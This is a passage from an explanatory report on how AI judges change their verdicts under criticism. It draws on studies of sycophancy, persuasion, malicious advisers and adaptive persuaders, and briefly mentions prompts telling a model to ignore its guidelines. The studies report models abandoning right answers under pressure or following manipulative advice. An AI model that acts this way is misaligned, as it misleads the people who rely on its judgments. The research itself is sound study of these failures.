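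An official label settles which legal text applies, while an objection to the parking essay only gives a reason that a judge may reject. If the judges change their ratings when the objection is in their prompts, the published objection probably had no effect because it never reached them. If their ratings stay the same, the objection may be weak or already familiar, or the judges may be rejecting a sound criticism.

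## Whether models that change their opinion move toward the truth

A judge that keeps its verdict after reading an objection may be stubborn, or it may have good reason to give the critic little weight. The right response depends partly on how often the critic objects to sound claims. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If the odds are those that the claim is sound, then

odds after the objection = odds before × P(objection | sound) / P(objection | unsound).

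Suppose a judge considers a claim 70% likely to be sound, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. An indiscriminate critic objects to 90% of sound claims and 95% of unsound ones, so its objection multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and lowers the probability only to about 69%. A selective critic objects to 10% of sound claims and 80% of unsound ones, so its objection multiplies the odds by 0.125 and lowers the probability to about 23%.

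A judge that ignores the indiscriminate critic's objections is therefore responding almost correctly. It would learn more from the absence of an objection, which multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.05 = 2 and raises the probability to 82%. Many AI critics probably resemble the indiscriminate one, because a model instructed to write an objection will write one whether or not the claim is sound, much as Thelwall's models found "clear errors" in most published articles.

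This calculation uses only the fact that the critic objected, but a judge can often check the argument too. Suppose a critic objects to every claim, and its objections pass the judge's check for 60% of unsound claims and 5% of sound ones. An objection that passes multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by 0.05/0.60, which lowers the probability from 70% to 16%. One that fails multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, which raises the probability to 85%. So a critic that objects to every claim can still be useful to a judge that checks its arguments, and an objection that fails should make the judge more confident in the claim.

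### The break-even ratio

Researchers can test whether a model's revisions help on average by using questions with an answer key. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which the model revises right answers, and *b* the rate at which it revises wrong ones. With only two possible answers, every revised wrong answer becomes right and every revised right answer becomes wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

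(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*.

As Tang and Lin point out in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, this is positive only if

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*. Revision raises accuracy only if a model is more than this many times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one.

At 90% initial accuracy, the break-even ratio is 9, meaning a model must be nine times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one to keep its accuracy unchanged. Suppose a model revises 10% of its right answers and 29% of its wrong ones, a ratio of nearly 3. Out of 1,000 answers, it fixes 29 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 90 of the 900 right ones, so its accuracy falls by 6.1 percentage points. To break even, it would have to revise 90% of its wrong answers.

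*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and shows that the requirement rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it corrects every error. The condition also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, as long as *b* counts only the wrong answers that become right.

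Reading another model's solutions can make a model more accurate or less accurate. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right alone. After reading solutions from the weaker Mistral model, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

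More accurate models may also be worse at correcting their remaining errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the strongest model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors when it reviewed its own work, while two weaker models corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. For the strongest model, revision raises accuracy only if it changes fewer than about 1.1% of the right answers to wrong ones.

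The break-even ratio assumes that every answer meets an objection. If the critic objects to a share *u* of wrong answers and a share *v* of right ones, the change in accuracy becomes (1 − *a*)*ub* − *avh*, and the condition becomes

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × *v*/*u*.

The new factor, *v*/*u*, also appeared in Bayes' rule. For the selective critic it is 0.125, which lowers the requirement at 90% accuracy from 9 to about 1.1. The model that lost 6.1 points would gain 1.4 if it responded to this critic's objections at the same rates. The indiscriminate critic lowers the requirement only to 8.5. How selectively a critic objects can therefore matter more than how well the judge tells good objections from bad ones.

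### Disagreement over 1,989 decisions

Tang and Lin tested whether models reach the break-even ratio. They collected 1,989 yes/no questions: 890 on medicine, 299 on scientific claims and 800 on contracts. Each came with an excerpt from a research abstract or a contract that was meant to settle the answer. Five models answered every question once, then reconsidered each answer under three conditions. In the first, the model simply thought again. In the second, it was told that "another assistant" had given the opposite answer. In the third, it was also told that this assistant specialised in the relevant field. The assistant never gave a reason.

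Depending on the model, models reversed 3.4–13.1% of their answers after a neutral request to reconsider, 11.5–21.1% after anonymous disagreement, and 11.5–23.7% after expert disagreement. The table shows the results for expert disagreement. Its last four rows come from a separate test of newer models on 250 questions with different prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the first five.

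| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers revised | Right answers revised | Ratio achieved | Break-even ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 28.2% | 16.9% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23.3% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 22.6% | 10.2% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 62.0% | 15.5% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
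| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 65.6% | 11.4% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 90.0% | 16.0% | 7.1% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model revised its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, so none changed its answers entirely at random. But all five models in the main test fell short of their break-even ratios and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points. The two small open-weight models came closest to breaking even. They reversed about as many answers as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but far more of their reversals fixed errors, a difference that reversal rates alone don't show.

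Labeling the other assistant an expert likewise led some models to reverse more answers without a clear gain in accuracy. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the label raised the reversal rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by about five points each. Llama's accuracy fell by 3.8 points, while Mistral's loss of 0.9 points could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate rose by 2.6 points with almost no change in accuracy, so most of its 16-point accuracy loss came from the disagreement itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer answers under the label, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher than under anonymous disagreement.

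Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model above break-even, but the evidence for this is thin because it reversed only seven of its 249 answers, correcting four and spoiling three. It corrected 14.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 1.4% of its right ones both when an expert disagreed and when it reconsidered without hearing any disagreement, so there is no sign that the disagreement helped. GPT-5.6 Terra also corrected the same share of its errors (22.2%) in both conditions, but it spoiled 12.6% of its right answers when an expert disagreed, compared with 3.6% when it reconsidered without disagreement.

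These losses do not prove that the models reasoned badly about the source. The other assistant contradicted every first answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong, about 10–17% of the time. By the Bayesian test, its disagreement carried no information, but the models could not have known this. A model that is 87% sure of its answer and believes that specialists are right 90% of the time should switch when a specialist disagrees. Tang and Lin accept that an expert label can move a rational agent when labels do indicate reliability. However, the models could also reread the excerpt. Tang and Lin later found that 48 of the contract excerpts lacked part of the relevant text, but excluding these questions made almost no difference.

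### The same argument from two sources

Tang and Lin had padded the prompts with filler sentences to make their lengths similar, but the amount of filler varied between conditions. To test the label's effect more cleanly, they removed the filler and had the anonymous and expert assistants give exactly the same two-sentence argument. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments. When assigned a wrong answer to defend, it often switched back to the right one, so they instructed it to start with the assigned answer and allowed up to four attempts.

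On about 250 questions, the expert label raised the reversal rates of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.8, 5.6 and 4.4 points. It lowered their accuracy by 4.8, 3.2 and 2.8 points, although only GPT-4o-mini's loss was clearly different from zero. The label raised reversal rates less in the four newer models, by 2.0 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). Some of the label's influence therefore remains even when the judge has an argument to assess.

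The requests in this test did not include the model's first answer as an earlier turn in the conversation, so the setting is closer to that of a fresh judge reading a claim and a critique together. The rates below show how the models treated arguments for right and wrong answers in the expert condition, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | Wrong answers revised after a correct challenge | Right answers revised after a mistaken challenge |
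|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% (21) | 28.1% (228) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% (26) | 24.7% (223) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% (33) | 15.7% (216) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.8% (27) | 9.9% (222) |
| Grok-4.5 | 28.0% (25) | 9.4% (224) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.6% (22) | 7.7% (181) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.2% (27) | 5.0% (221) |

All seven models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. GPT-4o-mini corrected two-thirds of its errors, but it had so few to correct that its accuracy still fell by about 20 points. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected six answers and spoiled 11. Tang and Lin collected the newer models' first answers in July and their second answers in September, so the arguments may not have caused some of those models' changes.

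The newer models followed mistaken arguments much less often than the older ones, but they also followed correct arguments less often. This fits the concern that models which learn to resist pressure also miss valid corrections. The older models were 2.1 to 2.4 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, and the newer ones were 1.5 to 4.4 times as likely. Grok-4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seem to have become more selective, while the other two mostly became harder to persuade. However, each model had only 21 to 33 wrong answers, so two or three different responses could change this pattern.

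### Stated reliability

A model could come closer to the Bayesian ideal by giving a source more weight when it has evidence that the source is reliable. Tang and Lin's models responded to such evidence in the right direction, but not always by a sensible amount. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.4% of its answers after anonymous disagreement and 1.4% after disagreement from an expert who might be wrong. An anonymous assistant might be wrong too, so admitting fallibility should not make an expert less credible than an anonymous assistant.

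Exact figures allow a stricter test, which a model passes if it switches only when a source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma failed this test in the city experiment. When it could not see its first answer, it usually abandoned answers in which it was up to 77% confident, even when the adviser's accuracy was no better than chance.

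*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) used the same rule to build training examples. Some of its test cases set prestige against accuracy. A model should keep its answer when a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50% disagrees, and should generally follow an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%. After training on examples that included both the source's reliability and the strength of the model's own prior view, a model could follow reliable sources and reject unreliable ones. So the trade-off between accepting sound corrections and resisting bad ones is not inevitable. However, the source in these examples reported its own reliability, and a critic on the open web can claim any level of accuracy.

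Models may also fail to act on what they know about a source. In *Under the Influence* (2026), six leading models worked on tasks with an adviser that was sometimes malicious. The models could accurately assess the adviser's intentions when asked, but they remained susceptible to its malicious advice. One remedy was to ask for this assessment explicitly and use it in a probabilistic calculation of what to do next. A judge may likewise need a prompt to consider how often a critic objects before deciding how much an objection should count.

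### Asking for evidence before a revision

Tang and Lin also tried an "evidence gate", an instruction to revise only if the excerpt itself supported the change, and to rely on the excerpt rather than the source label if the disagreement brought no new evidence. When the expert gave only an answer, three proprietary models spoiled 76 right answers with the gate, down from 171 without it, and corrected 45 errors, up from 39. The models became more selective rather than just more stubborn, which is the kind of improvement needed to break even. They still spoiled more answers than they corrected.

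The gate worked less well when the expert gave an argument. In the test without filler, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 20.2% of right answers to wrong ones with the gate, compared with 24.7% without it. A similar reduction for GPT-4o-mini could have been due to chance, and the other five models showed no significant change. In a version with filler, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed more answers with the gate (8.5%) than without it (3.6%).

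A likely reason is that a bare answer contains no evidence, so it is clear how the instruction applies. An argument that cites the excerpt appears to meet the gate's condition, and the model must then check whether the argument misreads the excerpt. The gate requires that check but does not make the model better at it. A published critique nearly always contains arguments, so the modest results are more relevant here.

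### What a high share of corrupting changes means

Researchers sometimes report the share of changed verdicts that moved away from the correct answer. With two possible answers, this corrupting share is

*s* = *ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*b*).

If a judge revises right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, *h* and *b* cancel and *s* equals *a*, its initial accuracy. A judge that is right 90% of the time and reverses verdicts at random will therefore have a corrupting share of 90%. The model in the earlier example, which was nearly three times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, would have a share of 76%. In Tang and Lin's main test, 70.1% of the reversals under expert disagreement were corrupting, while initial accuracy averaged about 87%. The models therefore revised wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, but they still lost accuracy overall because most of their reversals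 were corrupting.

The corrupting shares in *Jagged Judges*, 56–63% under scripted challenges and 70% against the adaptive persuader, need the same treatment. An invented example in its appendix illustrates the problem. A judge gets three of five items right, and the persuader reverses all five verdicts. The corrupting share is 60%, which reflects only the judge's initial accuracy, since the judge showed no preference for abandoning right verdicts. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio *b*/*h* that a given share implies:

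| Initial accuracy | Ratio if 60% of changes are corrupting | Ratio if 70% of changes are corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 3.9 |

A ratio below 1 means that the judge was more likely to abandon a right verdict than a wrong one. If Meta's judges were right about 80% of the time at first, they were reasonably selective about which verdicts they abandoned, even against the adaptive persuader. If they were right only half the time, which is possible because Meta chose difficult items, the pressure made them worse at telling right from wrong. The corrupting share alone is not enough to tell which case applies. It does show that accuracy on yes/no verdicts fell, because any share above 50% means that more verdicts were spoiled than corrected.

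The higher corrupting share under the adaptive persuader is also ambiguous. Its arguments may have been more misleading than the scripts. But it also reversed many more verdicts, and a judge may change its more certain verdicts only as the pressure grows. If those verdicts are more often right, the corrupting share will rise toward the judge's initial accuracy as the persuader reverses more verdicts.

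Models show a similar pattern when they review their own answers without outside pressure. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models reviewed their own answers, improving 233 and worsening 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to spoil and more errors to fix. In 69.6% of the answers that went from right to wrong, the model had identified an error that did not exist.

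## How criticism affects opinions on questions without an agreed answer

Researchers cannot score a revised opinion of the parking essay as a correction or an error, because whether cities should require parking depends partly on how people weigh drivers' convenience against cheaper housing, and no discovery will settle that tradeoff.

On questions without an agreed answer, researchers check whether arguments change a model's stance, whether arguments for opposite sides change it equally, and whether the arguments that persuade people also persuade models. High scores on these measures don't guarantee good judgment. A model that adopts whatever view it last read would score well on the first two, and a model persuaded by exactly the same arguments as people would share their mistakes.

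### Arguments for one side, the other or both

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested models on 107 contentious issues in the United States, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The issues and about 1,000 human-written arguments came from ProCon, Encyclopaedia Britannica's debate website. A model rephrased each question neutrally, and the tested models then chose between two positions. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and four others answered only on the ten where the first five disagreed most.

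They define a model as open-minded on an issue if different sets of arguments lead it to different answers. To score this, they find the sets of arguments that reverse the model's usual answer and measure how far each one moved the share of answers. They multiply each shift by 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three-to-one mixtures and 3 for balanced arguments, then add up the results. They divide the total by 9, the maximum, and multiply by 100.

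Suppose a model always favours one side, switches completely whenever most of the arguments oppose that side, and otherwise keeps its view. It gets 1 point for the one-sided case and 2 for the three-to-one case, so it scores 3 out of 9, or 33 out of 100. To score 100, it would have to abandon its view even when every argument supported it. A higher score is not always better, and Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say how open-minded a model should be. They note that the score also measures how easily someone who controls a model's sources could manipulate its stance.

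On the full set of issues, scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten most disputed issues, Grok 3 scored 10.6 and Grok 3 mini 5.7. These seemingly low scores may understate the effect, because the formula as written compares the shares of the most common answer before and after criticism, so a move from 100% "pro" to 100% "con" would count as no change. The worked example instead compares the shares of "pro" answers, which would capture that move. If the published scores follow the formula, they miss complete reversals, so results on individual issues are a better guide to the size of the effect.

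Some of those effects were very large. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when it saw only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when it saw only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, negatively when it saw only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour cut negative answers to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument moved more than half of the answers on at least one issue. An objection beneath a persuasive essay is also a single dissenting argument, so it could have a large effect on models' opinions on some issues.

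On other issues, the models started with firm views. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments. Every model tested on the full set had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its stance. A few arguments backfired. For example, one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to the ban.

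Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side, including in 83.3% of its answers on gun control. It stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. A critique could therefore lead a judge to state an opinion after it had declined to give one. Researchers should count this separately from a change of opinion.

The models in these tests might have followed the side with more text rather than the side with better reasons. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) partly tests this with five open-weight models and 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion. When the prompt listed arguments for "yes", Llama 3.3 70B's "yes" answers rose from 10% to 43% of the questions. Most answers that began as negative or neutral still stayed that way. Models were less likely to agree when the arguments were replaced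 with ones written for a different question, so the content of the arguments mattered. But an argument about an unrelated question is easy to dismiss, and a harder test would compare strong and weak arguments on the same question.

### Discussion and reading

Geng and colleagues tested two ways a critique can reach a model, through discussion with an opponent and through reading. In the discussions, two models debated for up to ten rounds, or one used a particular technique, such as supplying facts, to persuade the other. They discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that one model had answered and another had refused). In the reading tests, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political topics online, then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion.

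The table shows the share of stated opinions that changed, with the share of changed choices in practical tasks in brackets.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% (40.6%) | 72.7% (43.3%) | 13.5% (10.1%) | 1.7% (9.9%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% (40.0%) | 27.2% (37.8%) | 18.4% (17.8%) | 10.6% (14.9%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% (23.9%) | 37.8% (25.0%) | 12.2% (9.1%) | 10.1% (8.1%) |
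| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% (17.8%) | 24.4% (19.4%) | 6.7% (15.6%) | 5.3% (10.8%) |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% (23.3%) | 10.8% (24.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% (25.6%) | 9.5% (23.6%) |

All four models that did both kinds of task changed more stated opinions after discussion than after reading. This does not establish that discussion is more persuasive, because the questions also differed. The safety queries were ones that models had already disagreed on. A changed opinion on a safety query could also mean that the model now refuses a request it would have answered, which is not quite the same as a new opinion on a contested claim.

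Online research changed stated opinions the least. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright restrictions, which lead research agents to collect short excerpts instead of long documents. A model that finds a published critique through search may likewise see only part of it. GPT-5's answers to the political questions changed by 1.7% after online research, which suggests that few of them vary by chance. Most of the 13.5% change after reading therefore probably came from the texts.

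The gap between stated opinions and choices also appeared outside debates. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice as many choices as stated opinions. During one-sided persuasion, stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A panel's ratings may therefore not reflect changes in what the same models would do.

The changes in Grok 4's stated opinions after reading don't seem to have depended on particular arguments. In a small test with selected conservative texts and ten survey questions, its opinions shifted in 90% of cases. When Geng and colleagues masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each question, they still shifted in 90% of cases. The model may have picked up a text's general outlook and applied it to the questions. The masking relied on similarity of meaning, so it could have missed relevant arguments made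 in different terms, and the results for progressive texts were less regular. A short objection about crowded streets conveys little general outlook, so its effect probably depends more on its specific content, as in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment.

### Comparison with human readers

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A user who changes their view awards the successful reply a "delta". The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had won a delta and one that had not. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

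To measure agreement with the real posters, Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Because half of the replies had won a delta, *p*ₑ is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which corresponds to agreement on about 59% of replies. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079, or 54%. Guessing would give 50%.

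The models made different kinds of errors. GLM-4.7, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini were *resistant*, meaning they rejected replies that had persuaded the poster more often than they accepted replies that had not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 were *receptive*, meaning they did the opposite. MiniMax-M2.5 made both errors equally often.

The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7, the most resistant model, accepted about 38% of the replies that had persuaded the poster and 27% of those that had not. Gemini, the most receptive, accepted about 84% and 75%. With similar gaps of 11 and 9 points, the two models were about equally poor at predicting which replies had worked. They differed mainly in how readily they accepted any reply, so Gemini's higher reversal rate does not show that it was better at identifying persuasive arguments.

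All eight models became more resistant when they judged, as outside observers, whether a reply would change the poster's view. In that role, Gemini accepted only about 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the unsuccessful ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster pressures a model to accommodate the challenger, much as a user's rebuttal does. A judge that rates the parking essay differs from both setups because it gives its own opinion instead of playing someone else or predicting their reaction.

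Models and people also differed in which replies persuaded them, though both were more often persuaded by longer replies and replies with links. People were more likely to accept replies that introduced new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, but only about 1% of replies did this. Appeals to credibility had more effect on models than on people. A panel may therefore overrate an objection that restates the essay's terms and cites an authority, and underrate one that raises a new consideration.

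Low agreement with the posters does not necessarily mean the models judged poorly. Each label records one person's reaction, and another person with the same opinion might have reacted differently. The models also knew nothing about the posters beyond their posts. Knowing how much agreement to expect would require a second group of human readers to judge the same replies.

Peer review provides another human comparison, since expert reviewers often disagree about a paper and there is no agreed right answer. Kargaran and colleagues found that most ICLR reviewers kept their scores after the authors' rebuttals. They fitted a statistical model to predict the changes from the scores before the rebuttal, the reviewer's participation and the kind of reply the authors gave. A reviewer's own initial score was the strongest predictor, with an average weight of 0.67, followed by the other reviewers'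 mean score at 0.37. Evidence-backed clarification by the authors had a weight of 0.15. Reviewers were more likely to raise their score if it was low or if the others had rated the paper highly. Disagreement between reviewers fell by about 9–10% after the rebuttals.

Models are therefore not alone in being sensitive to other judges' scores. This sensitivity may also be reasonable, because another reviewer may have noticed something important. Every reviewer could see the other reviews, so these data can't show whether reviewers were responding to such points or wanted to conform. The initial score also matters partly because a low score has more room to rise. Scores rose more often when replies gave evidence and less often when they offered vague defences, so content seems to have mattered too, but the analysis shows only correlations.

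### Sixty-nine models and the case for denying AI experience

A panel may reject an argument because it judged the argument weak or because it already held the opposite view. *We Gave 69 AI Models the Best Case for Denying AI Experience* (2026), a self-published web article, illustrates the problem. In an earlier session, 69 models from 23 providers had all agreed that "confident denial" of AI experience was unjustified. To check whether the models had just followed that session's framing, the organisers gave them seven arguments for confident denial. These included the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could produce fluent answers without understanding them, and the argument that training explains everything models say about themselves. After each argument, a fictional advocate of AI consciousness conceded some points.

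One model endorsed confident denial and seven explicitly rejected it. The other 61 fell in between, and most models acknowledged some strengths in the arguments. Their most common objection was that a process might involve consciousness even if it can be explained without it. In another session, no model accepted a deliberately flawed proof that AI systems have experience. The article presents the three sessions as evidence that the models evaluated the arguments rather than merely agreeing with them.

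The results count against the simplest kind of sycophancy, in which a model accepts whatever conclusion it reads. But a fixed opinion would also explain all three results. A model that already considers AI experience an open question will reject confident denial whichever side the arguments support, and will also reject a proof of experience. It can do both without weighing any of the arguments. The article mentions no baseline in which the models stated their view before reading the arguments, so the results don't show whether the arguments changed any model's opinion.

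Models probably start with trained leanings on AI consciousness. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces these leanings to post-training. The phrase "as an AI language model", a standard opening for denials of consciousness, occurred about 0.3 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a large collection of general text. It occurred roughly 2,400–2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers used to turn the open-weight model OLMo 2 into an assistant.

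Other developers have instead asked their models to express uncertainty about whether they are conscious. Šekrst notes that Anthropic asks its Claude models neither to assert nor to deny consciousness in its constitution, a published statement of how they should behave. James Diacoumis described a similar change in OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec. If several developers train their models to express uncertainty, agreement among those models may reflect shared policy more than separate judgments.

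The framing of a question also strongly affects models' answers. The small version of OLMo 2 that Šekrst tested denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When the prompt asked for one word and no hedging, it denied consciousness 15 times and claimed it nine times. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed consciousness 19 times. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, found similar shifts in some of 115 models. GPT-5.1, for instance, denied having preferences in 5% of conversations when asked to choose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, but denied having experience in 85% when it later completed a survey about its thinking. DeTure argues against training models to deny experience, but the variation between formats does not depend on that argument.

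Many verdicts in the 69-model exercise may also have depended on the phrase "confident denial". The seven arguments could have persuaded a model that AI experience is unlikely, and the model could still have rejected a confident denial of it. Asking each model for the probability of AI experience before and after it read the arguments would have revealed such a change in opinion.

### Principled stability or closed-mindedness

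If a judge keeps its rating after a good objection, that single result is not enough to tell why. The judge may be firm on principle, having already considered the point, and users have reason to want an assistant whose views do not depend on the last text it read. Or it may be closed-minded, and would have kept the same rating however good the objection was.

A principled opinion should not change for reasons unrelated to the merits of the claim. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with varied prompts and found that stances stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Mistral's stance changed on 19 of the 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini's was the most stable. If a model's opinion changes with the prompt but not in response to a good argument, its resistance to the argument is probably not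 principled.

How firmly a model holds to its verdict can also depend on the order of speaking. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters had disagreed about them. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave their first verdicts separately, they disagreed on 464 disputes. Over the following rounds, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of these and Gemini in 412. But when the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to conform to verdicts it had already seen. Its firmness seems to have come largely from committing to a verdict before seeing the other model's, which is hard to reconcile with a settled moral view.

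A clearer sign of closed-mindedness is a model that recognises a point is strong but doesn't act on it. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models reasoning problems in which new evidence should have overturned an earlier conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the evidence as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but its revised conclusion was right only 20.3% of the time. These problems had correct answers, but researchers can make the same comparison for a contested claim by asking a judge how much an objection weakens the essay and then asking for a new rating. If a judge said "slightly" and left its rating unchanged once, that would mean little, because a five-step scale may be too coarse to show a small change. It would be stronger evidence of closed-mindedness if the judge repeatedly called objections serious and never changed its rating.

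Researchers can also test for closed-mindedness across many questions without an answer key. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner cannot expect to become more confident in its current view, because if it could, it should be more confident already. Its starting opinion should therefore not predict the direction in which it will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting the line

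Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b*,

where *b* is the initial degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and Δ*b* is the change after further reasoning. The score is β₁. It should be zero, and a positive value means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned.

When six models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive, meaning that claims the models already considered more likely tended to gain more probability. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions about ICLR papers and 0.103 for opinions from ChangeMyView. At 0.103, a claim that starts with a probability of 0.9 gains about 0.04 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.5. In forecasting, where the outcomes later became known, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions. Models may therefore be most entrenched on questions where nobody can check their answers.

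Some of this apparent strengthening of belief may come from how it was measured. He et al. had another model infer each belief from the text, starting with the opening of the answer. If a model opens cautiously and then sets out a view it held from the start, its belief will appear to strengthen even though it hasn't changed. The experiment also mainly studied models' own reasoning, so it provides less evidence about how they respond to outside criticism.

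A judge that knows its critic objects to every essay should lower some ratings after strong objections and raise others after weak ones. Across many essays, these changes should roughly cancel out. If the judge's average rating falls substantially, it is giving the objections too much weight, even if each reduction looks reasonable by itself.

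## What a panel of models adds and what discussion takes away

One judge's rating of the parking essay may reflect that model's quirks more than the essay's merits. A panel should reduce this problem, because the other judges can outvote a mistake that only one makes. This is the idea behind the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If nine judges each answer a yes/no question correctly 68% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. Adding more such judges moves the majority's accuracy toward 100%.

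A panel also helps a reader who doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 questions, and on average they answered 67.5% correctly. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). But Kohli needed an answer key to identify that judge, and contested claims don't have one. For someone who would otherwise pick a judge at random, the panel raised expected accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

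### Initial disagreement as a warning sign

How a panel splits also helps predict which verdicts will change under pressure. For each item in *Jagged Judges*, Meta's researchers counted how many of the nine judges shared the most common first verdict, then compared this number with how often the judges changed their verdicts when challenged. In all 84 combinations of judging task and challenge, verdicts changed less often on items with larger initial majorities. The average strength of the correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking a single judge the same question repeatedly was a weaker predictor (0.42), as was swapping the order of two arguments (0.37).

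Repetition might have done better in a different test. The researchers used a setting that minimises randomness in a model's answers, so most repeated verdicts were bound to match. The size of the majority was also less useful on some tasks. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.46 for yes/no verdicts on whether a political reply hedged, but only 0.01 for five-point ratings of the same replies under the adaptive persuader.

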